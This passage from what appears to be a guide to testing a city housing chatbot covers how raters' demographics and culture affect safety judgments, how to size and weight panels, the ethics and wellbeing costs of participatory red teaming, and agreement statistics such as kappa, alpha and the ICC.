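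*STAR* compares members of a group with everyone else, while *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compares many groups with one another. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 written prompts, each paired with the image an AI model generated from it. The researchers chose these pairs from more than 6,000 that people had submitted as unsafe, giving priority to images on which earlier judges had been most evenly split. The differences between groups are therefore probably larger than they would be on ordinary images.

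The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender (men and women), generation (three groups) and ethnicity (five groups). The main analysis covers 637 people. Each person scored about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

When people judged harm to themselves, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White one was 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest generations it was 0.503, a difference that is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice. When people judged what others would find harmful, the three probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502. The officials should therefore ask disabled tenants how a reply strikes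 them personally, because asking how it would strike tenants in general may hide part of the difference that they recruited disabled tenants to find.

The researchers learned more from combinations of characteristics than from single ones. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. This ratio was 1.04 for the youngest generation as a whole but about 1.4 for its Black members. Combining only age and gender gave no clear result for any group.

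Rastogi and colleagues also simulated a company that hires only a few evaluators. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everybody else, then compared the average scores. Of the 450 images used to test for bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 that the other panel flagged. A company with the wrong five evaluators would miss roughly one in twenty of these images and could not tell from its results that it had missed them.

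Professional training may not fix this. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images. They missed far more of the bias that DIVE's raters saw than of the sexually explicit material. But nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so the cause could be those backgrounds or what their training taught them to look for.

### Separating strict people from harmful items

Saakyan and colleagues wanted to know whether culture matters once age, gender and ethnicity are taken into account. They reviewed 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets, including DICES and DIVE, that gave both the raters' demographics and their country of birth, residence or nationality.

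They grouped countries into cultural zones using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions. The zones depend more on values and history than on location, so the Latin American zone includes the Philippines.

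To analyse the scores, they used a multilevel model, a statistical method that can distinguish a strict rater from a harmful item. In its simplest form, the score H that person i gives to item j is:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the average score, uᵢ is how far above or below that average person i tends to score across items, and vⱼ is how far above or below it item j tends to be scored across evaluators. The term εᵢⱼ covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a personal reason to mind that item.

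In DIVE, scores run from 0 to 4 and the average is 0.95. If a rater usually scores 0.6 above average and an image usually scores 0.4 above average, the model predicts 1.95. If she gives the image a 3, the remaining 1.05 is ε. The model also estimates the variance of each term, which was 0.36 between raters, 0.38 between images and their topics, and 0.97 for ε. Differences between raters therefore affected the scores about as much as differences between the images and topics they rated.

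Background then enters as two more terms:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + Dᵢ + Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is the sum of the adjustments for the person's ethnicity, age and gender, and Cᵢ is the adjustment for their cultural zone. With demographics alone in the model, being a woman rather than a man adds 0.25 to a DIVE score. The term uᵢ now covers only the strictness that background doesn't explain. If a background characteristic matters, adding it should make the model fit the scores better and shrink the variance of u. Saakyan and colleagues added demographics alone, then zone alone, then zone on top of demographics.

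| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Fall in variance between raters with demographics | Fall with cultural zone | Does zone improve on demographics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | No |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 4.4% | 18.4% | Yes |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | Yes |
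| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% | 1.7% | No |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% | Yes |
| CREHate | Hateful or toxic posts | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Severity | How upsetting kinds of harmful content are | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% | Yes |

Adding zone to demographics improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. The two exceptions are weak evidence against this. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters came from one zone, so there was almost nothing to compare. DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or Britain, where ethnicity may already capture much of what a person's country of birth would add.

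The effect of a demographic trait such as gender may also depend on the rater's culture. In D3, women in English-speaking countries scored text 0.26 points higher for offensiveness than men did, while women in the Confucian zone, which includes East Asian countries, scored it 0.28 points lower than men. An American company that balanced its American raters by gender would therefore still not capture women's views in a large part of the world. The researchers found no such interaction in the other seven datasets, but D3 had the best chance of detecting one because it is the largest and the only one with a balance of ages and genders within each zone.

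### What a reduction of 5% means

On average, demographics explained 5.25% of the variance between raters, and cultural zone explained 5.08%. Together they leave roughly nine tenths of it unexplained. People in the same group differ a great deal in how strict they are. In DIVE, two people of the same ethnicity, generation and gender would typically differ by about 0.65 points, more than twice the average difference between women and men.

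One disabled evaluator is therefore a poor guide to what disabled tenants think, however well the officials chose her. The officials need several, and the number matters more than finding somebody "typical". Even a panel with the right demographic mix can be unusually strict or lenient by chance. To compare two versions of the chatbot, the officials should have the same people score both. Otherwise, the version scored by the more lenient evaluators will look more respectful.

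The 5% measures only how well background predicts a person's general strictness, because D and C move that person's scores by the same amount on every item. Background can still matter when groups are equally strict but object to different things. Suppose disabled tenants score patronising replies three points lower than other tenants do, and score curt but practical replies three points higher. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the two differences cancel out and the model will find no effect of disability. The disagreement will all end up in ε, along with the lapses of attention.

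### Items that only one culture objects to

Saakyan and colleagues looked for disagreement about particular items by dividing the map into four quarters, according to whether a country leans towards traditional or secular values and towards survival or self-expression. They call an item culturally sensitive if people from exactly one quarter would probably judge it unsafe. A test without raters from that quarter would pass the item even though people there would probably consider it unsafe.

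One item was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. For each quarter, the researchers calculated the probability that a majority there would call the item unsafe, assuming beforehand that every rate of objection was equally likely. Five votes out of five give a probability of 98%, and none out of eight gives 0.2%. The item's score is the probability that one quarter objects multiplied by the probabilities that each of the others does not, which on these votes is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98. The researchers counted every item that scored above 0.5.

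By this measure, about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, ranging from 3.0% in Severity to 13.9% in DIVE. The analysis left out CulturalFrames and PRISM, and only nine items in NLPositionality had enough votes. In DICES, DIVE and D3, the lone objection came most often from countries with traditional and survival values.

The 10% is a share of all the items with enough votes, although the paper's conclusion suggests it is a share of the unsafe ones. It also depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 3.4% with a cut-off of 0.7 and to 1.4% with 0.8. If three people from each of two quarters judge an item, and two from one quarter object while nobody from the other does, the item scores 0.64. At the cut-off used for the 10%, it counts as culturally sensitive, although a single changed vote could have reversed the finding. In most of the datasets with graded scales, the researchers also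 counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe, to miss as little as possible. They call the result a rough estimate. It is good evidence that such items exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

One group's objection doesn't settle what the developer should do. Another item congratulated Uganda on resisting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries with self-expression values called it harmful, but only one of five from secular countries with survival values did. If a developer always sides with whoever objects, its system may refuse both to criticise a church and to repeat criticism of gay people. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this could lead to needless refusals and censorship, and suggest adjusting a model to where people use it.

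Since raters from four quarters are expensive, they tested whether AI models could stand in for them. They trained two small models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as people from each quarter would. They compared the results with a rule that labels everything unsafe. The models beat this rule on DICES and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quarters. Rastogi and colleagues also got weak results with a small Gemma model. Telling it which group to represent raised the correlation with that group's scores from 0.02 to only 0.23. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found, in *SIMBENCH*, that language models had particular difficulty simulating specific demographic groups. Larger and newer models may do better, but these results don't justify the officials using a model in place of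 disabled tenants.

A more modest use of models is to pick out items for people to review. Saakyan and colleagues trained the two small models to distinguish culturally sensitive items from items that every quarter considered safe. The better one scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of sensitive items found with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging everything would have scored 0.67. Half the items in this test were sensitive. In ordinary use perhaps one in ten would be, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The training on D3 also didn't carry over to CREHate or DICES. A city that wanted such a filter would first have to collect its own ratings from people of different backgrounds. It could then use the model to choose which items the next evaluators should rate.

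### Evidence that groups judge alike

Some studies suggest that information about individuals predicts scores better than demographics do. Saakyan and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, both from 2025, in which people's own rating behaviour was the better predictor of their safety judgements. They also cite a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues in which moral values were the better predictor. These findings are consistent with the small reductions in variance.

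But the officials don't have that information when they recruit, and collecting it from a large pool costs money. They also have a reason to recruit by group even if disabled tenants' scores match everyone else's, because disabled tenants have a stake in how the chatbot talks about disability. After recruiting the panel, the officials could ask everyone on it to score the same twenty replies and answer a few questions about their values. This would show who is generally strict, and whether a gap between groups remains after allowing for strictness.

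Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found hardly any difference between groups. They asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is afraid of layoffs should admit it to the team. In each dilemma, one action displayed a trait such as empathy. They collected ten judgements on each of the 2,262 dilemmas. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, while Americans and people from England both chose it 42% of the time. Among the larger groups, the biggest gap on any trait was six percentage points, between people under 35 and those aged 45 to 54.

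These people were mostly from two similar countries, and the researchers published no breakdown by ethnicity or disability. The dilemmas were about what to advise, not about whether a reply demeaned anybody. An average over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide opposite differences on individual ones, as the multilevel model can. The result is still a reason for the officials not to balance every panel on every characteristic. A mixed group of tenants will probably do for judging whether the chatbot gives sensible advice about a noisy neighbour. The officials should save the effort of matching for replies that concern a group's own treatment, where *STAR* and DIVE found differences.

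### How many people a small group needs

Suppose 1% of the city's tenants are blind, and the officials recruit 1,000 evaluators at random. About ten of them will be blind. If five of those ten find a reply disrespectful, the estimate for blind tenants is 50%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. This range comes from the usual formula for the 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated share and n is the number of people. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the margin is 31 percentage points, though the formula is only approximate for so few people. For the whole panel of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points.

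To get a useful answer, the officials can oversample blind tenants, which means recruiting more of them than a random draw would provide. With 100 blind tenants, the margin of error falls to about 10 points. Halving it again would take 400, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people sampled.

Oversampling distorts the figure for tenants as a whole unless the officials correct for it. Suppose they recruit 100 blind tenants and 900 others, and that 60% of the blind tenants and 10% of the others find a reply disrespectful. A simple count gives 150 objections out of 1,000, or 15%. But blind tenants are 10% of this panel and only 1% of the city's tenants. Reweighting gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so each blind tenant counts as 0.1 of a person and each of the others as 1.1.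 The result is 10.5%, the correct estimate for all tenants. Little precision is lost, since the citywide estimate is about as precise as one from 917 people chosen at random.

The officials should report the 60% as well as the 10.5%. Reweighting gives them an accurate answer about tenants in general, but publishing only that figure would hide the finding for which they recruited the extra blind tenants.

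DIVE is an example of oversampling, because Rastogi and colleagues recruited equal numbers for all 30 combinations of characteristics, regardless of how common each is. Its overall averages therefore don't describe the population of any country. Each combination has about 21 people. Even if all of them judged the same image, a 50% estimate would have a margin of error of 21 points, and each image usually had only about one rater from each combination. The dataset can show that groups differ across hundreds of images, but not what a group such as young Latinx women thinks of any single image. Hu and colleagues left such combined groups out of their benchmark because even large surveys included too few people from each.

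Asking the same ten blind tenants to score a hundred replies each doesn't solve the problem either. From the thousand scores, the officials would learn a lot about those ten people and which replies they like least. But if several of the ten happened to be unusually lenient, the overall result would be too lenient as well. The margin of error also doesn't account for people the officials' recruiting method missed, such as blind tenants who gave up on the chatbot.

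## Involving groups that the system may harm

Oversampling is a heavy burden on small groups. If 1% of a city's 20,000 tenants are blind, a panel of 100 blind tenants would include half of the city's blind tenants. Some will have answered the council's questions before and seen no result, so officials need good reasons to ask again.

There are two reasons to involve the groups that a system may harm in testing it. Members of a group notice harms that outsiders miss, as the matched evaluators in *STAR* did with "positive" stereotypes and blind participants did with pictures of guide canes. They also bear the consequences when a test misses something, so they have a claim to be heard even where outsiders would notice just as much. The critics of participation discussed here accept both reasons but object to how organisers treat participants.

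### Taking part without influence

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the ways American officials involved poor residents in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes into eight rungs, which rise with the residents' power over the result. The rungs might look like this in the housing test.

| Rung | Arnstein's category | In the test of the housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A tenants' organisation runs the test and decides whether the chatbot goes live |
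| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Tenants hold most of the seats on the body that decides |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Tenants and officials negotiate the rubric and the pass mark |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two hand-picked tenants sit on a board that can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Tenants score replies, and officials do as they like with the scores |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A leaflet tells tenants how the city tested the chatbot |
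| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Tenants who complain get a class on asking the chatbot better questions |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Tenants sign a statement of support for a test that nobody has explained |

Tokenism means that people can speak or advise but can't make sure that anyone acts on what they say. In Arnstein's examples from public housing, officials used tenants' groups to promote clean-up campaigns, which kept the tenants away from subjects such as arbitrary evictions and the three-month wait to replace a broken window in winter. In other neighbourhoods, surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most had answered without knowing what else they could have, such as free health insurance. A tenant who scores the chatbot's replies is in the same position if nobody tells her that the city could pay for a housing adviser instead.

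By this standard, a panel whose scores the officials can ignore is tokenism, however well they chose its members. But consultation can change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that residents overcharged by local shops needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Nothing had obliged the planners to listen. The housing officials can create that obligation by committing in advance to what they will change if the panel gives a low score.

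Arnstein's ladder of participation works less well as a target. Arnstein admits that it treats officials and residents as two uniform groups, and that in practice there might be 150 rungs. A higher rung also isn't always fairer, because a group shouldn't have more authority than its stake justifies.

Influence also depends on when the test takes place. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They found that testing often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when fixing a basic flaw would delay the product. One interviewee's team broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. If employees aren't listened to at that stage, invited tenants probably won't be either. The officials should run the test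 while they can still change the chatbot or cancel the contract.

### Work that benefits somebody else

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which talk of participation hides an exploitative arrangement. They point out that people already take part in AI by labelling images, solving the puzzles websites use to block bots, and coping with a system's errors, often unpaid or unaware that they are helping. They want organisers to treat this as labour by asking people for consent, letting them opt out, and paying them.

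The housing test would rely on such labour if the officials took conversations from the chatbot's logs without permission from the tenants who wrote the questions. Surveys take people's time too. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the surveyor got $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day". In some communities, residents were so tired of surveys that they demanded a fee.

Even when participants are paid for their time, others may profit from the results. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. The volunteers ran the project themselves, yet companies with more data and computing power could use the results in their products and give nothing back. The Māori community in New Zealand guarded against this. In 2018 its members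 recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to give companies the recordings. They insist that anything built from the data must directly and primarily benefit Māori people.

A city has the same problem if the company that supplies its chatbot keeps the tenants' scores and explanations and uses them to improve a product for private landlords. The city can forbid this in its contract, and tenants should know the terms before they start. They should also be free to refuse, as the Māori community did, and the city should not count their silence as approval.

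Birhane and colleagues raise two objections that a contract can't resolve. Open invitations tend to miss the people who are worst off, such as those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know anyone involved. And exercises that companies or other private bodies organise can't replace democratic decisions. A panel of tenants can establish that the chatbot is condescending, but the elected council should decide whether to close the telephone line. Birhane and colleagues also note that benefits such as confidence and new contacts are slow and hard to measure, so participation can look wasteful in a cost-benefit analysis. That warning is fair, but the same difficulty makes it hard to check an organiser's claim to have empowered anybody.

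### What a local panel can change

The chatbot probably runs on a foundation model, a general model that many organisations adapt. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to involve the public in developing such models and concluded that there is a "participatory ceiling". The companies that control the models have little reason to share decisions, and people have little to apply their knowledge to when a model is meant for every purpose. A teacher, for example, can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but has less to go on if asked whether being respectful or conveying clear intentions matters more for a language model. Red teaming can go a little beyond consultation when outsiders discuss their findings with the developer, but the developer still decides how to respond.

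Suresh and colleagues suggest moving most participation closer to where models are used. People affected by an application could help decide whether it should use a model at all. The paper also proposes a layer between the foundation model and its applications, made up of shared tools and rules for a whole field, such as health care. Charities, unions or local governments could own this layer. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so the layer's effect on power is still a prediction.

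In housing, tenants' organisations in several cities could pool their rubrics and examples of bad replies, so that blind tenants wouldn't have to explain the same insult to every council. Each city's panel would add what is specific to that city. The councils couldn't retrain the underlying model, but each could change its chatbot's instructions, switch supplier or go back to answering tenants by phone.

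### What 45 minutes did to twenty people

Participation can also hurt people. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. People from these universities are commonly stereotyped as less able, which affects them in hiring, friendships and marriage.

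The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might involve offensive content, and 117 people volunteered. They used a questionnaire about trauma symptoms to exclude seven people with signs such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, and gave those seven information about counselling. They also asked about past experience of the stereotype, and then chose 20 people. After a short training session, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like them, and filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

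| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge you by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how you value your group and think others value it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, a measure of how much those changes varied. If the changes followed a bell curve, 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people became more distressed, and 0.47 that about 68% lost some collective self-esteem. The fall in collective self-esteem only just reached statistical significance, and with six measures, one such result could easily occur by chance. The evidence for the rises in distress and negative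 emotions is much stronger. Individual self-esteem held steady on average, although a study of 20 people could miss a small fall.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One participant said that when the AI spoke, it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because its data came from society at large. People can take a chatbot's insult for the general opinion, so it may hurt more than a stranger's.

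Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. In interviews they described a sense of agency. They said they had turned experiences of discrimination into a skill, become more critical of AI, and helped to protect others like them. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be why individual self-esteem held up, but they didn't test the explanation. One participant said of the hurt that "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical, a view that relies on the organisers using the results.

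The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effects of reading offensive text, doing a tiring task or answering questions about discrimination twice. It also didn't have outsiders do the same job, so it can't show that these participants found harms that others would have missed. The researchers didn't follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted.

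Tenants who only score replies may have an easier time than people who have to provoke harmful ones. *AURA* (2024) reports that people who were better at red teaming could feel worse about having made a model produce harmful output. But reading such output can also be unpleasant. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 30.2% of the people who labelled toxic text said it affected their well-being "much more" than similar tasks without such language, and another 32.1% said "a bit more". In one task in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), only 13 of 209 people reported a worse effect than from similar work. Part of the gap arises because the 2021 figures use each person's most negative answer from repeated surveys, and differences in the material may explain much of the rest. Officials can't tell from these numbers how their own tenants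 will react.

### Who ends up with this work

Inside companies, red teaming often goes to people who can't easily refuse it. Ren and colleagues heard about a government project in which six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and about another red team of four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health.

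A woman at a technology company said that the job of checking AI-generated pornography had passed from men to women. By her account, men who found it distressing moved to other work or left, and managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. The allegation is serious, but the evidence for a wider pattern is thin because it comes mainly from her account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. The evidence about interns and junior staff comes from more than one workplace.

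The same thing could happen at the housing office without anyone intending it. If the department has one disabled employee, colleagues may start sending her every reply that mentions a wheelchair, on top of her normal job. Treating her experience as expertise would mean giving her time to review the replies, paying her for that work and letting her say no.

### Judging painful material together

Evaluators usually work alone and can't change the categories they use. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, tried a different arrangement with 79 people from 35 countries, including activists, journalists and researchers. The participants labelled news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, marking harmful practices such as blaming the victim and good ones such as explaining the wider problem. They were building a dataset, not testing an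 AI system, but they had to make the same sort of judgements as evaluators.

The organisers supplied a first list of categories, and participants changed it. For example, they added a category for grammar that excuses the killer by leaving him out of the sentence. Participants in an opening workshop in three languages disagreed on some points, including whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, so the organisers held separate workshops in Spanish and English. There they aimed for a "tactical consensus", their term for a practical agreement that a group negotiates for a particular purpose. This worked better for the Spanish speakers, who were mostly from Latin America, than for the English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. The participants also shared feminist commitments, and a mixed panel of tenants and landlords would lack such shared commitments.

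Participants could choose how much to do. About 45 attended the second round of workshops, and 28 went on to label articles on their own. Gao and colleagues conclude that more participation isn't always better, because the subject is painful and not everyone can or wants to be deeply involved. This usefully corrects the ladder. Tenants who only want to score ten replies should be able to do just that, as long as those who want to argue about the rubric can do so.

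### Before the session

If the officials go ahead, they first have to decide whether the test is worth what it will cost the tenants. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, express the value of an evaluation *a* as

u(a) = E[information gained] − Σⱼ wⱼ E[harmⱼ] − E[cost]

where E means the expected amount and each wⱼ is the weight given to one kind of harm, such as distress or loss of privacy. Nobody can put exact numbers into this formula, but it gives the officials a reason to look for a gentler test that would teach them as much. Tenants could score replies that the chatbot has already given, for instance, instead of provoking new insults. Gupta and colleagues also warn that totals hide who suffers. A test that costs twenty people one unit of distress each has the same total as one that costs four disabled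 tenants five units each, and the second is harder to justify.

The officials should then approach tenants through organisations that the tenants already trust. Bussu, Parry and Arya (2026), in *Care, Creativity and Connection*, recommend this after seven pilot projects with marginalised groups in seven European countries. The pilots weren't about AI, and the recommendation comes from the project's own evaluation. It is still better support than most steps here have. An organisation may know the blind tenant who gave up on the chatbot, and may already have a file of complaints that would save its members from another survey. It will not know everybody, and Birhane and colleagues caution that the word "community" can hide differences in power, so the officials should also invite people who belong to no organisation. (Relying on one designated community lead is another option, which comes up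 with AI models as evaluators.)

Organisers need to settle pay before anyone agrees to take part. Kim and colleagues paid participants 38 dollars for a session of two to two and a half hours. Gao and colleagues paid nothing for the first workshop, then 60 dollars for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and 100 dollars to participants who led a group. For labelling articles, everyone got 40 dollars, and those who labelled at least five got another 50 to 150. Someone who labelled 60 articles earned at most 190 dollars for that work, or about 3 dollars an article. The organisers hadn't announced these amounts at the start, and some payments arrived late because their universities weren't set up to pay people abroad. The case for paying rests on fairness, since neither study compared different rates to see whether pay improves the scores. The city should name the sum in the invitation,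 pay promptly, and check whether the money would reduce a tenant's benefits.

It is unclear how well screening for trauma protects participants. Five of the 20 people who passed the Korean screening still had worrying reactions, and without a comparison nobody knows how many such reactions the screening prevented. Screening also excludes people whom discrimination has hurt badly, who may have the most to tell. A city that screens should offer the people it excludes another way to contribute, such as a private conversation with someone from a disability organisation.

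Tenants can give meaningful consent only if they know what the task may feel like, and the officials can use the Korean results to describe it. Kim and colleagues warned participants in the advertisement and again aloud before the session. They also cite research in which people who already knew about stereotypes or biased technology suffered less from exposure to it. The officials could therefore explain beforehand that a chatbot can be confident and wrong, and that its reply does not represent society's judgment.

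### During and after it

Everyone should be able to stop at any moment and keep the full payment. The Korean participants could, and one asked to finish ten minutes early. But the officials can't rely on tenants to stop when the task starts to harm them. The Korean group's distress rose, yet 14 of the 20 wanted to continue, so this almost certainly included some people who were getting more upset.

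A fixed limit helps with this, although nobody seems to know what it should be. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on answering hate speech, recommends no more than three hours a day, with regular breaks, meetings to discuss problems and an explanation of the work's purpose. It calls such precautions "enough" to safeguard people's mental health. That is too confident, since the Korean participants became distressed despite a 45-minute limit and more safeguards than these.

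Filtering can remove material that the test doesn't need. In *AURA*, people who looked at harmful content for longer stretches rated blurring and hiding faces as more useful, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.48. These ratings are opinions about the tools and don't measure well-being. Filtering text can hide what evaluators need to judge. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a system that hides the target of a hateful comment or softens its wording, and lets comment moderators reveal the original. A tenant can't judge whether a reply demeans wheelchair users if the system has hidden the reference to wheelchairs or toned down the condescension. The city should remove threats and pornography unrelated to the question, and leave in the insults it wants tenants to judge.

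Aftercare in the Korean study was a five-minute guided meditation, an interview and debriefing, and contact details for free counselling during the following week. No participant reported lasting distress, but this doesn't show that the aftercare worked, because the researchers took their last measurements before it began. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) proposes further safeguards for red teamers, borrowed from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Gao and colleagues set up a group chat and a weekly video call, where people could discuss difficult articles or just talk. One participant later told the organisers that the conversations in the calls were "profoundly enriching", which is encouraging but only one person's opinion. Employees may be able to turn to their employer for support, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that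 volunteers and crowdworkers get only what the organisers choose to provide. The city should therefore budget for counselling before it invites anyone.

### A say in the rubric, and an answer

The evidence is stronger for giving participants a say in the definition. The categories changed repeatedly during the feminicide workshops, and the community rubrics for images included requirements that a language model had left out. This is another reason to involve tenants before settling the rubric. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a labelling task might take months this way, while a small team could define it alone and outsource it within a week.

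Reporting back is the cheapest step and is easy to forget once the scores are in. Bussu and colleagues found that communities in many settings had trouble influencing policy, partly because what they said didn't fit the forms of evidence that institutions use. The researchers call for money and staff time after the event as well as before it. No study here tested whether hearing back makes people more willing to take part again, but Arnstein's residents had plainly lost patience with questions that led to nothing. The officials should tell every tenant on the panel what the scores were, which replies the city has changed, and which requests it turned down and why. They should send this in a form that a screen reader can read, before asking the same tenants for anything else.

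## Measuring and improving agreement between evaluators

If one tenant gives a reply a 5 and another gives it a 2, the chatbot's result depends partly on which of them scored it. The officials can measure how often evaluators disagree and try to reduce it, but they should first decide whether they want agreement. According to Coyne, they should expect it from evaluators who report a fact, but not from evaluators who give evidence about a community's views.

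### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two evaluators read the same 100 replies and call each one "disrespectful" or "fine".

| | Second evaluator: disrespectful | Second evaluator: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: disrespectful | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| First evaluator: fine | 8 | 70 | 78 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, but two people who never read the replies would also agree on many of them. The first evaluator says "disrespectful" 22% of the time and the second 18%. If they handed out their labels at random, both would say "disrespectful" about 4% of the time (0.22 × 0.18) and "fine" about 64% of the time (0.78 × 0.82), so they would agree on about 68% of replies. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

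κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The evaluators' agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it.

Kappa measures agreement between two evaluators who have sorted the same items into categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, the basic version treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement.

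### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Most panels have more than two people, and each person scores only some of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of evaluators and allows for missing scores. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The tester chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. If the tester uses the square of the distance between two scores, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. For the table above, alpha is also 0.38.

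The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It divides the variation in the scores into differences between replies, differences between evaluators and everything else, much as Saakyan and colleagues' model does:

ICC = σ²(replies) / [σ²(replies) + σ²(evaluators) + σ²(error)]

This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out σ²(evaluators), so how harsh each person is doesn't affect it. If one tenant scores four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between evaluators. The officials need absolute agreement if the chatbot has to reach a pass mark. Consistency is enough if they only want to know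 which of the chatbot's two versions is better and everyone on the panel scores both.

*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the intraclass correlation, so a report should name the one it uses. Some forms measure the reliability of a single evaluator's scores, and others measure the reliability of the average of several evaluators' scores. If the reliability is 0.40 for one evaluator, it is about 0.77 for the average of five. A panel's average can therefore be fairly stable even when any one member's score is a poor guide to another's.

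### When disrespect is rare

Suppose the chatbot improves, and two evaluators label another 100 replies.

| | Second evaluator: disrespectful | Second evaluator: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: disrespectful | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| First evaluator: fine | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

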